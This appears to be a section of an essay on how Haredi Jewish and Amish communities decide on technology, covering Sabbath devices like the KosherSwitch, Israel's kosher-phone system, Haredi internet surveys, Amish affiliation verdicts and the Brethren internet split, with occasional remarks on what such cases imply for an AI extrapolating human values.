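The Talmud permits some work that a person causes only indirectly, which rabbis call *grama*. Someone may place barrels of water in the path of a fire, so that they burst and put it out. But someone who throws grain into the air for the wind to separate from the chaff has broken the Sabbath, even though the wind does the separating. Rabbis had to explain the difference. Broyde and Jachter record three answers:

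- The fire takes a while to reach the barrels, but the wind works at once.
- The wind is already blowing when the person throws the grain, but the fire has not yet reached the barrels.
- People normally winnow with the wind, but they don't normally put out fires with barrels.

All three explanations fit both old cases, because rabbis devised them to do so, but they give different results for new devices. An AI could learn every Talmudic verdict on indirect action and still have no way to tell which explanation to apply to a new device.

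The KosherSwitch is a wall switch that its inventor, Menashe Kalati, promoted through a 2015 crowdfunding campaign. According to JTA, a piece of plastic inside the switch blocks pulses of light. The user slides the plastic aside, and at a random later moment a pulse gets through and turns on the lamp. Kalati's company says that because of the delay and uncertainty, the user has not caused the lamp to turn on. A rabbi quoted in the Orthodox Union's *Is the KosherSwitch Kosher?* (2015) says that in practice the lamp takes about 30 seconds to turn on. The article lists four definitions of indirect action and finds that the switch passes under two and may fail under the other two.

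The reaction was mostly hostile. Yehoshua Neuwirth, whose endorsement appeared in the promotional video, wrote that he had never considered permitting such a device except for the sick or for security. The Haredi leaders Shteinman and Kanievsky declared in a public letter that using the switch broke Torah law, whatever its internal mechanism.

Noach Oelbaum, another rabbi in the video, said that the switch involved no forbidden work, but his son told JTA that his father considered it a desecration of the Sabbath's spirit. If only the categories of forbidden work mattered, Oelbaum would have had no reason to object. His view is fairly good evidence that the Sabbath's purpose can affect a verdict even when the technical argument favors permission.

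However, *Will we ever see the light*, a column in The Jewish Chronicle, points out that observant families already control their lighting with timers, and some use lamps with a cover that blocks the light. If controlling the light destroys the spirit of the Sabbath, these should be objectionable too. Timers could be defended on the grounds that setting them on Friday leaves the Sabbath itself free of such decisions, but this defence doesn't apply to the lamps, which people may cover and uncover during the Sabbath. Precedent may explain some of the difference in treatment, since timers had become normal long before the KosherSwitch appeared.

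### Designing a device to fit a ruling

Yisrael Rosen, one of the switch's main critics, headed the Zomet Institute, an Israeli organization that designs devices for use on the Sabbath. Its engineers and rabbis start from a ruling, identify what makes an act forbidden, and build a device that lacks that feature. For example, the prohibition on writing concerns permanent writing, so Zomet developed a pen whose ink disappears after a few days, according to 99% Invisible's *Sabbath Mode*. This could let a hospital keep medical records on the Sabbath. Zomet has also adapted wheelchairs, hospital beds and electric scooters, many of which rely on indirect action.

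Critics say that this kind of engineering follows the rule without serving its purpose. Nevins begins with Abraham Joshua Heschel's description of the Sabbath as "a day of detachment from things, instruments and practical affairs." A house full of indirect switches could satisfy the rules about work and still feel as it does on an ordinary weekday. The Mennonites' steel-wheeled tractor is almost the opposite case, because the wheels are there to prevent the use that the church fears.

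Zomet's answer is to limit who uses its devices. ChabadInfo's *Poll* reports Rosen as saying that its indirect devices are for people who absolutely need them, such as physicians and senior security officers, and that he would never permit them for the general public. The restriction on users, not the mechanism, protects the Sabbath for most people, because a cheap copy without the restriction would work just as well.

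Abraham also raises a technical objection. Inside, one of these scooters works through a chain of indirect causes, but its rider sees a machine that moves when someone presses a button. Both descriptions are true, and Jewish law has no rule for which one a rabbi should use. Abraham reads the Chazon Ish as concerned with whether the user brings the device to life, so the complicated mechanism may make little difference.

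Few people understand both the law and the engineering well enough to argue about this. When Abraham was a doctoral student in physics, a relative asked him to comment on a book about electrical devices by a Professor Lev, who could find almost no other qualified readers. Abraham disagreed with parts of it. He later saw some of its conclusions enter standard handbooks, and people now treat them as settled law. In his view, much depended on who happened to be involved when the rules were forming.

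Zomet is now training more people to do this work. Its first course for rabbis on halakha and technology ended in July 2026, according to *איך פוסקים הלכה על AI?* (Amar, 2026), an article in the Israeli outlet Arutz Sheva. Participants from across the religious and Haredi public studied sensors, smart homes, medical equipment, self-driving cars and AI. The course's director, Harel Dvir, said Zomet was sharing the ways of thinking and deciding it had developed over decades. The training should reduce mistakes about how devices work, but it will also make later agreement among these rabbis harder to interpret, because the same teachers will have taught them which features of a device to look at.

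## Regulation and surveys: phones and the internet among Haredi Jews

Haredi leaders oppose smartphones mainly because of what people can see and say on them. The Sabbath laws give rabbis no reason to forbid the phones on weekdays, and to limit them leaders have relied less on legal argument than on a certifying committee and on schools that turn children away. For the Amish there were only anecdotes about hidden phones, but Israeli survey researchers regularly ask Haredim whether they use the internet, so we can compare the rules with what people report doing.

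### From a total ban to filtered access

Israeli Haredi rabbis at first banned the internet outright. *Haredi Society and the Internet*, a 2022 paper from the Israeli security think tank INSS, reports that as people came to need the internet more, rabbis condemned it more strongly in public but allowed some individuals to use it to earn a living. Private companies then began to offer filtered connections. Rabbis permitted these for work only, and told people to use them as little as possible and never in public.

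From late 2004 to early 2007, rabbis and Haredi newspapers campaigned against third-generation mobile phones, which could go online. The Israeli phone companies eventually agreed to sell a "kosher phone" that had no internet or texting and couldn't call erotic or gambling services. A new body, the Rabbinical Committee for Communications, decided which phones qualified.

On May 20, 2012, more than 40,000 Haredi men filled Citi Field, a baseball stadium in New York, for the best-known American protest, a rally about the dangers of the internet. The anthropologist Ayala Fader, who has done long fieldwork among Haredi Jews in New York, says the leaders first wanted a total ban and accepted filtering as a compromise.

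In Israel, Rabbi Chaim Kanievsky compared the destructive power of smartphones to that of weapons, and another rabbi publicly smashed a smartphone. About a year later, The Forward's *Kosher Smart Phone Arrives as Ultra-Orthodox Tech Taboo Shifts* reported that two companies were launching smartphones for Haredim. One sold Google's Nexus 4 with web browsing permanently disabled and a store of 600 approved apps, which included banking and navigation but not secular news. The other sold the Mugan ("protected"), which had the committee's approval and couldn't make calls, apparently so that people would use it only when they had to. Buyers of either phone had to explain why they needed it and name a rabbi who approved. The sellers accepted work as a reason but not recreation, and they refused to sell to young yeshiva students.

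In 2014 Kanievsky and another leading rabbi permitted filtered mobile internet for people who needed it to earn a living.

### Approved phones and recognizable numbers

The basic kosher phone still makes only voice calls. Cellular Israel's *Understanding Kosher Cell Plans and Numbers in Israel*, a vendor's help page, explains that the phone must display a symbol meaning "approved" and that a kosher SIM card works only in a kosher phone. Kosher numbers also start with distinctive digits, such as 0527 or 0548, so people can tell whether a caller is using an approved phone.

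Parents without an approved phone number can't enroll their children in Haredi schools, and Haredi media may not advertise businesses that use other numbers, according to a 2022 Religion News Service article that The Times of Israel ran as *‘Kosher’ phone freedom policy changes are hard to swallow for ultra-Orthodox rabbis*. A man with an unapproved phone can't count toward the ten men needed for public prayer, and other families avoid arranging marriages with the children of smartphone users. Vigilantes have wrecked shops that sell smartphones and assaulted customers.

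Prices had a less obvious effect on whom people called. *What's Kosher About Kosher Phones?* (Tzarich Iyun, 2022) describes its Haredi writer's former phone plan, which included 500 free minutes for calls to other kosher phones. All other calls cost half a shekel a minute. The writer talked freely with people who had kosher phones and called everyone else only when necessary.

All this fits Iannaccone's model of religion as a club, since people who openly use a smartphone lose benefits that depend on membership. The model also predicts that leaders will resist more as mobile phones spread through the community, and *The smartphone and its punishment*, a study of the sanctions, finds that they did. But leaders who only wanted to protect children would also have resisted more as the danger grew.

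The ban on texting is more informative because a text from one Haredi to another need not contain anything secular, so the wish to keep out secular culture can't fully explain the ban. *It's the text, stupid* (2019), which draws on interviews with anti-cellphone activists and on online discussions, separates the texting ban from the fear of improper content, which concerns the community's external boundaries. The Religion News Service article suggests that one motive for the ban is that Haredim can use messaging apps to criticize their rabbis and turn to lay people for guidance instead. An AI that extrapolated only from the Haredi fear of secular culture would probably have allowed texting. It would have been more likely to predict the ban if it had also considered how much Haredim value rabbinic authority.

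### The fight over phone numbers

Since 2007, Israelis have been able to keep their phone numbers when they change providers. The law made an exception for kosher numbers, which people could transfer only to another kosher plan. Yoaz Hendel, a communications minister in a government without Haredi parties, wanted to end this exception.

In July 2021 he banned the committee from blocking calls to welfare services and state institutions, and required phone companies to publish the numbers they blocked, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Kosher cellphone service faces day of reckoning*. That November, dozens of senior rabbis went to his office to argue against the larger reform. He announced it anyway in spring 2022. It would let anyone over 18 move a kosher number to an unrestricted provider and use it with a smartphone, according to The Times of Israel's *Despite Haredi ire, minister OKs full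 number mobility on kosher phone lines*.

Protests in Jerusalem turned violent, and one rabbi said the reform was worse than the Holocaust. Yet everyone could have kept their kosher phones under the reform. It would only have stopped people from telling from a caller's number what kind of phone the caller had. If the leaders had wanted only to give members a way to avoid the internet, they would have had little reason to object so strongly.

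The rabbis explained their objection openly. Menachem Stein, a prominent campaigner against non-kosher phones, compared the number to a skullcap. When he sees a kosher number on his screen, he knows the caller is "one of us," which he would no longer know if the number could belong to an iPhone. Another rabbi called the kosher phone "a kind of ghetto" and said that the Haredi public wanted to keep it. Reserving these numbers for kosher phones marks the community's boundary and also serves the Haredi value of separation.

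Ashuri, Shacham and Vidmann (2025), in *Do mobile phone numbers have politics?*, describe how the leadership also tracks phone numbers to identify members with unauthorized phones. They examined 1,905 posts that members wrote on a Haredi online forum after the ministry announced its reform. These members treated phone numbers as instruments of economic, political and cultural power, and as a way of drawing the community's boundaries. People who post online already use the internet, so they probably had more to fear from this supervision than most Haredim, and may have noticed it more.

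The reform was due to begin on July 31, 2022, but in August the High Court suspended it with an interim order. JPPI's *High Court Snuffs Out Hope for Tech-Savvy Haredim*, a commentary from a Jerusalem think tank, predicted the delay would end the reform. Hendel's government then lost power, and his successor, Shlomo Karhi, promised to cancel it. Israel National News quoted him as saying the ministry should leave such choices to individuals. Hendel's supporters had also appealed to individual choice, because they thought community members couldn't choose freely while their phone numbers showed what kind of phone they had.

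*טלפון כשר בכיס אחד, טלפון חכם בשני* (Tzimuki, 2026) reports that the separate numbers still exist and that court proceedings about them were still pending in October 2026. A law passed in July 2026 makes kosher phones easier to live with by requiring the tax, social security and immigration authorities to send recorded voice versions of their digital messages to people whose phones can't receive texts. Arutz Sheva's *בשורה לבעלי הטלפונים הכשרים* (2026) reports that people had missed deadlines and paid needless fines because they never got the messages. If the bargaining explanation is right, the law should help the texting ban last, because it makes the ban easier to obey.

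### What Haredim report doing online

According to the *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky 2026), 68 percent of Israeli Haredim used the internet in 2024, compared with 93 percent of other Jews. The Haredi figure was 39 percent in 2014. The data come from the government's annual Social Survey, which changed its question in 2023 to exclude smartphone browsing. The 2024 figure therefore omits the use that rabbis object to most, and a Haredi man who goes online only with a hidden smartphone could truthfully answer no.

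Cahaner and Malach give an almost identical figure, 69 percent, for people aged 20 and over. But the Israel Internet Association's *Internet and The Ultra-Orthodox Community In Israel* (2022) found that about 80 percent of 795 Haredim interviewed by telephone used the internet in their daily lives. Green (2022), in *Survey*, dates the interviews to 2021 and adds that half of the users had no internet connection at home. Differences in the questions may explain some of the gap.

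Hendel argued that the kosher phone system no longer made sense when more than half of Haredim were online. The rabbis answered that most of these people used the internet carefully and only to earn a living. INSS largely agrees with the rabbis. In its 2020 figures, 70 percent of Haredim had no mobile phone with internet access, and a research company estimated that 78 percent of Haredi home connections had filters.

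The rabbis were probably right that most people were careful, but not that they went online only to earn a living. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Two Thirds of Ultra-Orthodox Are Online* reports that in 2020 only 58 percent of Haredi users went online for work, while 62 percent used online banking and 73 percent searched for information. It also reports that half of Haredi users were on social networks, which would be about a third of all Haredim. INSS puts that share at 15 percent. The two may have defined social networks differently, for example by including or excluding WhatsApp.

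Still, most of this use seems fairly compatible with the values behind the ban. Only 10 percent of Haredi users played games online. Parents were stricter with their children than with themselves. Among Haredi children, 13 percent used the internet, compared with 75 percent of other Jewish children.

The gap between rule and practice is clearer for computers. Many Haredi schools require parents to declare that they have no computer at home, yet 64 percent of Haredi families own one. Some of these families must be choosing schools that don't require this, and others are presumably signing false declarations.

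It is harder to find out how many people carry both a kosher phone and an ordinary smartphone. In August 2026, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, Isaac Amit, said at a hearing that a large share of Haredim reportedly carried both, the kosher one "to show off." He later apologized, explaining that Haredim themselves had spoken of displaying the kosher phone as a kind of identity tag. An article in Tzarich Iyun says that every Haredi knows the joke about reaching into the wrong pocket, and cites a statistic that 87 percent of residents of Beit Shemesh, a heavily Haredi city, own two or more mobile devices. But many residents aren't Haredi, and the statistic doesn't show what kinds of devices people there own.

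Two other figures suggest that roughly a fifth or more of Haredim used both a kosher phone and WhatsApp, which an ordinary kosher phone can't run. JPPI reported in 2022 that 84 percent of adult Haredim used kosher phones, and 37 percent of Haredim used WhatsApp that year, so the two groups must have overlapped by at least 21 percent of Haredim. Some of these people would have used WhatsApp on a filtered phone that their rabbi had approved, so the overlap doesn't show how many were breaking the rules.

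### Did the leaders adapt or give way?

The Forward records two explanations for the first approved smartphones. Baruch Shapira, a rabbi who had been close to a leading Haredi authority, saw them as a way to fight ordinary smartphones, because people with a kosher alternative would be less tempted by an iPhone. On this account, leaders kept the same value and found a better way to serve it. The researcher Amiram Golan thought the public had forced the change by disobeying the ban. He said the rabbis knew that "you cannot have curbing rules on a public that cannot withstand them."

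The dates support Golan. Internet use among Haredim had already risen from 28 percent in 2008 to about 40 percent when the 2014 permit appeared, although some of these users had individual permission. About 15 percent were using mobile internet before the permit, and the share doubled to 30 percent by 2020. INSS uses this increase to argue that the leaders' approach was working. Many people may have waited for permission, but mobile internet was spreading through Israel anyway, and the figures don't show how many of the new users had approved phones.

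Israeli rabbis banned television from Haredi homes in the 1960s, and fewer than half of Haredi households own one today. The internet also brings secular culture into the home, but the ban on television has held better. The obvious difference is that few people need a television to do their jobs or deal with their bank. Shapira could reply that the internet is also easier to filter, which gave rabbis an option they lacked with television, but they developed filtering only after people began to need the internet.

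Age differences also suggest that need drove the change. Among Haredim, 49 percent of families in their twenties have a home internet connection, compared with 57 percent of those in their forties and fifties. Among other Israeli groups, the rate stays level or falls with age. If the main cause were young people rebelling against their parents' values, the youngest Haredi families should be the most connected. Regev and Miletzky think older Haredim are more connected because they need the internet for work.

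The ban gave way because people needed what it prohibited, but Haredi values shaped the rule that replaced it, as Amish values shaped the black-box phone. A company that wanted only to satisfy its customers would not have removed the web browser, let alone the ability to make calls. The vetted apps and the refusal to sell to young students also follow from Haredi concerns about secular content and Torah study. But the lack of calls also meant that the Mugan's owner still needed a second phone, and so might keep a number that the committee controlled.

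Some members helped to enforce the limits. Katz (2026), in *מעייריב*, a Haredi news program, reports that the Hebron yeshiva gave its students a free filtered device but required a security deposit. Some students found that changing a setting let them install other apps, and they told the yeshiva. Its staff closed the loophole and warned that anyone who didn't bring in his device for the repair would lose his deposit. The students who reported the problem seem to have accepted the reason for the filter, but the yeshiva evidently didn't expect every student to.

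### Protection and control

Critics say the rabbis now care more about control than about protection. The sociologist Shlomo Fischer told Religion News Service that the protest had nothing to do with content and "the rabbis are afraid of losing their authority." JPPI calls the committee a monopoly run by a few power brokers who block numbers arbitrarily. The Haredi party Shas answers, in Israel National News' *‘Brazen mockery’* (2026), that kosher phone owners have chosen to raise their children in "a protected and pure environment."

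This dispute is partly about what counts as a value. Regev and Miletzky list submission to rabbinic authority as one of the central principles of Haredi life. A rule that protects the rabbis' authority may therefore apply a core value, even though the rabbis benefit from it. Even if Fischer is right about the rabbis' motive, that doesn't show that they abandoned Haredi values.

The blocking of phone numbers is harder to defend, because the committee has blocked support centers for victims of sexual and domestic violence, and organizations that help people leave the community. Shlomit, a Haredi mother of eight, told Religion News Service that she accepts most of the rabbis' decisions, but that many women keep a second phone because of problems like violence at home. In February 2026, more than four years after Hendel's rules, The Jerusalem Post relayed an Army Radio report that the blocked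 lines included a psychiatric hotline for suicide prevention. One phone company said the committee alone decided what to block.

Blocking organizations that help people leave fits the value of separation, but blocking a suicide hotline almost certainly conflicts with Haredi values, because Jewish law puts saving a life above even the Sabbath. An AI that extrapolated those values competently would unblock the hotline. The committee may have blocked it by mistake or as part of a broader ban on outside counseling, so the case is better evidence of poor judgment than of a desire for power.

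Some of the committee's strongest opponents were rabbis. According to Haredim 10's *Rabbi Edelstein established an alternative body*, Edelstein, one of the most senior Haredi leaders, set up a rival organization after concluding that the committee didn't want to serve the whole Haredi public. He wanted "clean and kosher media" too, so his complaint was about how the committee ran the system. In September 2026 a competing kosher phone service, SIM Mehadrin, reached a settlement with the committee after legal battles. Katz expects the settlement to lower prices.

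A writer in Tzarich Iyun makes a different criticism, that the kosher number was supposed to show that someone avoided the internet but now shows only that they own a kosher phone. Many Haredi smartphones have no filter, and the writer thinks leaders should spend less effort defending the number and more teaching people to use the internet carefully. If this is right, the boundary marker has outlasted much of the practice it stood for. That could be a sign of value drift, but people might also still hold the value and be unable to live by it.

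Some smartphone users seem to be in the second position. One reader commented on the essay that smartphones had harmed the whole family, even with filters, but that giving them up felt impossible. Esty Shushan, who heads a Haredi feminist organization, wants the emergency numbers unblocked but argues against widespread smartphone use. She has a smartphone and told Religion News Service, "I wish I didn't have to."

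## Comparisons: groups with shared values and different verdicts

Amish churches offer many more separate verdicts to compare than Haredi communities do, because each Amish district decides for itself, while a few central bodies make most of the Haredi phone rules. According to Roth (2014), in *In This Issue*, all Amish groups reject car ownership, affirm the Dordrecht Confession (a Mennonite statement of faith from 1632), and regard community life as an essential part of their identity. If these shared commitments determined whether a group allows refrigerators, we would expect most Amish groups to have the same rule.

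Districts that have similar rules and recognize one another form an affiliation. *The Amish*, a 2013 book by Donald Kraybill, Karen Johnson-Weiner and Steven Nolt, counts more than forty affiliations. Petrovich (2017), in *More Than Forty Amish Affiliations*, reduces them to six, plus some unattached congregations, because many of the forty are in full fellowship, meaning their ministers may help lead each other's communion services. For example, *The Amish* counts Arthur, Illinois, and Elkhart-LaGrange in northern Indiana as two affiliations, though they are in fellowship and have almost identical rules. When two such groups agree about a device, they may just be matching each other's rules.

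### Where verdicts agree and where they scatter

The table shows part of a chart from Amish America's *Amish Technology Use in Different Groups*, with the most restrictive groups at the top. "Some" means churches within the affiliation differ.

| Affiliation | Motorized washing machine | Indoor flush toilet | Pickup baler | Mechanical refrigerator | Milking machine | Tractor in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
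| Swartzentruber | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Buchanan/Medford | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Geauga I (Ohio) | Yes | Yes | Some | No | No | No |
| Holmes Old Order (Ohio) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | No | No |
| Elkhart-LaGrange (Indiana) | Yes | Yes | Some | Some | Some | No |
| Lancaster (Pennsylvania) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| New Order, non-electric | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
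| Kalona (Iowa) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Share of all Amish who use it* | 97% | 70% | 50% | 40% | 35% | 6% |
| *Chance that two agree* | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.89 |

The last row estimates the probability that two groups drawn at random agree about a device. If a share p of groups permits it, both permit it with probability p² and both forbid it with probability (1 − p)², so they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². At p = 0.9 this is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. At p = 0.5 it is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the lowest possible value and the same as if each group had tossed a coin. These results are only rough, because the chart's percentages are shares of all Amish people rather than of groups, so large affiliations count for more.

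Two Amish churches picked at random would agree about half the time on whether to use balers, refrigerators or milking machines. They would agree 68 percent of the time on rototillers, which 20 percent of churches use, and 82 percent of the time on pressurized lamps, which 90 percent use.

Cars and television both score 1.0. Cars do so partly by definition. Nolt notes that most academic studies count a group as Amish only if it forbids owning cars, so a church that allows car ownership drops out of the sample, as the Beachy churches did. The agreement on television is more informative. Beachy churches have allowed cars since the late 1920s, and most now permit filtered internet, but they still forbid television. Because this ban has lasted through so many other changes, it probably does rest on something these churches value. However, members give up little by following it, as with the Haredi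 television ban, so the bargaining explanation predicts the same agreement.

### A single scale

The groups' verdicts vary in a regular way. In the full chart, which covers eighteen groups and fifteen devices, a group that permits one of the less widely permitted devices nearly always permits the more widely permitted ones too. If we leave out the mixed entries, only a handful of nearly 250 verdicts break this pattern. One exception is the settlement at Milverton, Ontario, which accepts milking machines but not balers or flush toilets.

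The Amish call churches at the restrictive end of this scale "low" and those at the permissive end "high." Someone who knew the order in which churches usually accept technologies, and roughly how high a church was, could predict most of its verdicts without knowing any Amish theology. But the prediction would be based on other verdicts, so it wouldn't support the claim that the values alone settle the cases.

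It does suggest that the disagreement is milder than the coin-toss figures imply. Churches seem to rank the devices similarly and to differ mainly in how many they allow. They may agree about which devices are most dangerous, as the value-led account predicts, or about which are most useful, as the bargaining account predicts. Either way, an AI could learn the ranking from a few churches, but it would still have to find out each church's cutoff.

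### Why churches stop at different points

The anthropologist Karen Johnson-Weiner compared restrictive and permissive Amish groups in a 2014 article. As *In This Issue* summarizes it, some groups minimize innovation to preserve family farms and shared labor, while others allow more as they adapt to economic change.

Johnson-Weiner, in *Keepers at Home* (2017), describes how groups responded as farmland grew expensive. Those that considered the small farm essential to religious life moved to regions where land was cheap and kept their old methods. Others stayed and allowed larger workshops or wage work, along with the equipment these required. Economic pressure alone doesn't explain why they chose differently, because both kinds of group faced the same shortage of land and moving was expensive too. They also seem to have disagreed about how much of their faith depended on farming.

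Her interviews suggest that the restrictive churches correctly predicted the effects of labor-saving machines. A freezer lets one woman do the work of several. With less housework and more bills, women in permissive communities often look for paid work. A Lancaster woman said most farmers near her hire outsiders with big machines for the harvest, because "there's no one around to help." In a Swartzentruber community, a woman who had spent all day making egg noodles with her sisters considered whether a noodle machine would save time, then asked, "What would we girls do?" Someone who knew how much the Amish value mutual dependence could have predicted her response.

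But the permissive churches were also trying to protect family life. A greenhouse owner in Lancaster County started her business partly because her family no longer lived on a farm and her children needed something to do. A bishop let his niece open one of the county's first Amish quilt shops on condition that she kept it in her home. She was later glad of the rule because it kept her at home while her children were small. This is a fairly good example of someone later endorsing a rule, though she was still in business and had reason to think well of it.

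Boundary marking also has some support. According to *Makers and Markers of Distinction* (2014), which uses a federal survey of household spending from 1935–36, plain groups set themselves apart through technology, both from the world and from one another. Yet before the late nineteenth century, Amish farmers used the same tools as their neighbors, and often better ones. They had valued separation for two hundred years without using machines to express it, perhaps because the earlier machines didn't threaten it.

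The Swartzentrubers are a difficult case for the explanation that rival groups choose rules in order to differ. They left the Ohio mainstream in the 1910s and have since split several times, which Petrovich attributes mostly to personality clashes and misunderstandings. All but one of the factions shun members who leave for another faction. Yet their rules on technology are nearly identical, and Swartzentrubers themselves often have to ask which faction a stranger belongs to. Shared values would explain this similarity, but so would precedent, since the factions all inherited the same rules.

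Better evidence of convergence comes from two groups with different origins. The Kenton churches began with families who left the fairly permissive Elkhart-LaGrange settlement in the 1950s. The Abe Miller churches came mainly from the Swartzentrubers, after objecting to tobacco and to Swartzentruber courtship customs. Kenton became stricter about technology, while the Abe Miller churches started out strict, and the two groups now have nearly identical beliefs and ways of life. They did not converge independently, though, because the Abe Miller churches look to Kenton for informal leadership, and Kenton's leaders persuaded them to give up the Swartzentruber rule on excommunication.

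### More recent verdicts

In Petrovich's 2017 account, few mainstream Old Order districts forbid milking machines, but the chart shows refusals in several large settlements. If both were accurate for their time, these churches have moved toward the same verdict. The most likely reason is bargaining, because dairy buyers' requirements had made refusal expensive.

Phones have had the opposite effect. Some districts around Shipshewana, Indiana, permit smartphones. The Andy Weaver churches, a conservative affiliation that began in Ohio in the 1950s, rarely tolerate any mobile phone. Swartzentrubers in upstate New York won't even speak into a landline, according to Nolt, and ask neighbors who aren't Amish to make calls for them.

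Electric bicycles are newer still. University of Chicago Divinity School's *Today's Amish Are Plain, Not Simple* describes dozens of Amish people riding them in Holmes County, Ohio, in 2021, often with children. A local dealer said the bicycles make commuting over steep hills safer and less tiring. Allowing a vehicle with a short range makes sense if the car ban is meant to keep people near home. But the Swartzentrubers, who also ban cars, forbid even ordinary bicycles.

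### The Brethren and the internet

The Old German Baptist Brethren are a plain church from another branch of the Anabaptist tradition. They drive cars, and an Annual Meeting makes rules for all their congregations. In 2009 they lost more than a third of their members in a split partly over internet use. Bluffton Icon's *University colloquium* (2013) reports the account of Gerald Mast, a communication professor at Bluffton University in Ohio who studied the dispute.

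In 1992 the Annual Meeting permitted computers for "serious and worthwhile" purposes at home and at work, but not for games and other entertainment. Networked computers soon made that distinction hard to maintain. In 1996 the Meeting ruled against using the internet, to maintain separation from the world. Some members came to think it had legitimate uses, and in 2005 one congregation called it a "simple information tool" and asked for an investigation of its uses, dangers and possible safeguards. A committee wrote a long report that, according to readers, described the dangers but conceded some good uses. The Meeting postponed its answer in 2007 and again in 2008 because no subcommittee could write one likely to win unanimous agreement.

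In December 2008 the elders then turned to members' declining regard for the church's authority. They drew up resolutions listing seven threatening trends, including disregard for the counsel on the internet and a habit of interpreting the church's counsel for oneself. In 2009 the Annual Meeting adopted a report under which members were expected to agree that the church's interpretation of New Testament doctrine was scriptural and prompted by the Holy Spirit. The report took no position on any specific practice. Representatives put it to each congregation. The church counted silence as acceptance, and anyone who refused had 60 days to reconsider before losing membership.

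Membership of the Old German Baptist Brethren Church fell 39 percent, from 6,149 in 2008 to 3,748 in 2009, and the number of churches fell from 56 to 46, according to the Association of Statisticians of American Religious Bodies' *Old German Baptist Brethren Church*. Most of those who left formed a New Conference, which permits email and the internet and is more open to mission work. The New Conference's *III. Polity* describes the group's rules as a general outline of accepted practice.

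Mast thinks the division stemmed from a disagreement about whether the Annual Meeting's rulings were binding or advisory. He adds that members who used the internet despite the ruling seemed to do so for work, not out of disrespect. So the two sides could have separated even if they had agreed completely about what the internet does to people.

In 2013 the church that had kept the ban allowed members to use the internet if they needed it to keep their jobs. The same motion removed the words "at this time" from the 1996 ruling so that nobody would think the ban was temporary. The value of nonconformity explains the ban but not the exception. Israel's Haredi rabbis had made a similar exception for work, which is evidence for bargaining because the two communities have different scriptures and legal traditions but the same need for income.

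### Amish and Haredi women

*Negotiating agency* (Neriya-Ben Shahar, 2016) compares Amish and Haredi attitudes to the internet. Neriya-Ben Shahar gave similar questionnaires to 40 Old Order Amish women in Lancaster County and 42 Haredi women in various parts of Israel. Assistants from each community found the participants by snowball sampling, in which each participant suggests others. The two samples didn't differ significantly in age or number of children, but the Amish women had eight years of schooling and the Haredi women fourteen on average. Neriya-Ben Shahar also stayed on an Amish farm six times, where she washed dishes and worked in the fields.

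| Answer | Amish women (40) | Haredi women (42) |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing the internet doesn't fit our community's values | 39 | 40 |
| I have used the internet | 8 | 21 |
| If our community allowed one of television, radio or the internet, I would choose none | 16 | 18 |

By the agreement measure, two of the Haredi women chosen at random would give the same answer about values 91 percent of the time, but would match only half the time on whether they had ever used the internet. For the Amish women, the figures are 95 and 68 percent. Nearly everyone agreed about the value, so an observer could learn little from it about who had gone online.

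The Haredi women used the internet mostly for work. Many Haredi men study instead of working, so their wives often have jobs outside the home, sometimes with free internet access. This makes the bargaining explanation plausible, though Neriya-Ben Shahar thinks it is too easy to attribute the whole difference to jobs, schooling and electricity. She argues that women in both communities gain standing by limiting their use, and act as gatekeepers who also decide when to allow some access. Some mothers took their children to the public library for a weekly internet session because they feared that strict rules would drive the children away.

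The near-unanimous answer about values may be weak evidence. Some women explained it by saying that their leaders or most of their community disapproved, so they may have been reporting a rule rather than working out what their values implied. When the women were asked which device they would choose if the rule didn't apply, about four in ten in each community still wanted none of the three. Neriya-Ben Shahar takes this as a sign that these women think independently and are stricter than their communities require. The rest chose a device, but they had been asked to choose one, so their answers probably overstate how many would welcome the change.

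Both samples are small and non-random, but they come from communities with no common institutions and produced strikingly similar language. An Amish woman wrote that the internet might be "Satan's tool," and a Haredi woman called it "a Satan, an angel of death." Neriya-Ben Shahar's 2024 book *Strictly Observant*, reviewed in Anabaptist World's *In strict sects, media pose a puzzle*, extends the comparison to media from newspapers to mobile phones.

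### Who decides

Disagreement shows up in different places depending on who makes the rule.

When Amish districts decide for themselves, their verdicts can differ from one church to the next. Members who dislike their district's rule can sometimes live under a different one nearby, and disputes can stay local. Adams County, Indiana, has seven Amish groups that don't take communion together, most of them small.

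The Brethren's Annual Meeting set one rule for 56 congregations, so they formally agreed, but their members were divided. If we treat the 39 percent who left as the share who rejected the 2009 report, two members chosen at random would have agreed about it with probability 0.61² + 0.39², or 0.52. Because the Meeting wanted unanimity, it kept the old rule for years while opinion divided, and then a large part of the church left at once. The Wenger Mennonites also have common rules but have avoided a comparable loss over the internet, so a central body doesn't always lead to a split.

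Under the Haredi phone committee, whose rules members can't vote on, much of the disagreement is hidden in people's second phones.

Hasidic groups whose rebbes have different aims may reach different verdicts. Neriya-Ben Shahar left Chabad out of her study because its members use the internet differently from other Haredim. Chabad, whose last rebbe made outreach to other Jews its mission, uses the internet to spread its message, while the groups she studied want to stay apart. A single leader can make such a choice quickly, without the years of committee work the Brethren went through. But because his followers obey him, it is hard to tell whether they would have reached the same verdict themselves.

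An AI that looked for agreement, as CEV requires, would therefore get different results from the same people depending on whether it consulted churches, members or leaders. Judged by their official rules, for example, the Brethren would have looked united in 2008.

### Retention

Retention rates don't settle these disagreements, because a group evidently doesn't have to be strict about machines to keep most of its young people. Amish America's *Amish Affiliations* notes that retention differs between affiliations. New Order churches generally keep fewer of their young people than the Old Orders do, but one of them, the New Order Tobe, keeps about as many, even though it permits tractors in the field and power from the grid. Wenger Mennonites also accept both, and typically retain 95 percent or more of their youth, according to Penn State University Press.

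Retention also depends on what happens to people who leave. Swartzentrubers excommunicate and shun anyone who joins another church, even another Amish one, while New Order churches rarely discipline members for joining a different Anabaptist church. So a young Swartzentruber with doubts has much more to lose by leaving, regardless of which church has understood its values better.

People who leave a group may still keep its values. The King churches, an early Amish group with New Order leanings, died out because their members gradually moved to car-driving Amish-Mennonite churches. Many of them may have believed that they were following the same faith in a better setting.

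A church can also look more stable after losing its dissenters. The Brethren were shrinking by roughly a hundred members a year before the division. Membership rose by 18 in the year after it, when the people most likely to leave had already gone.

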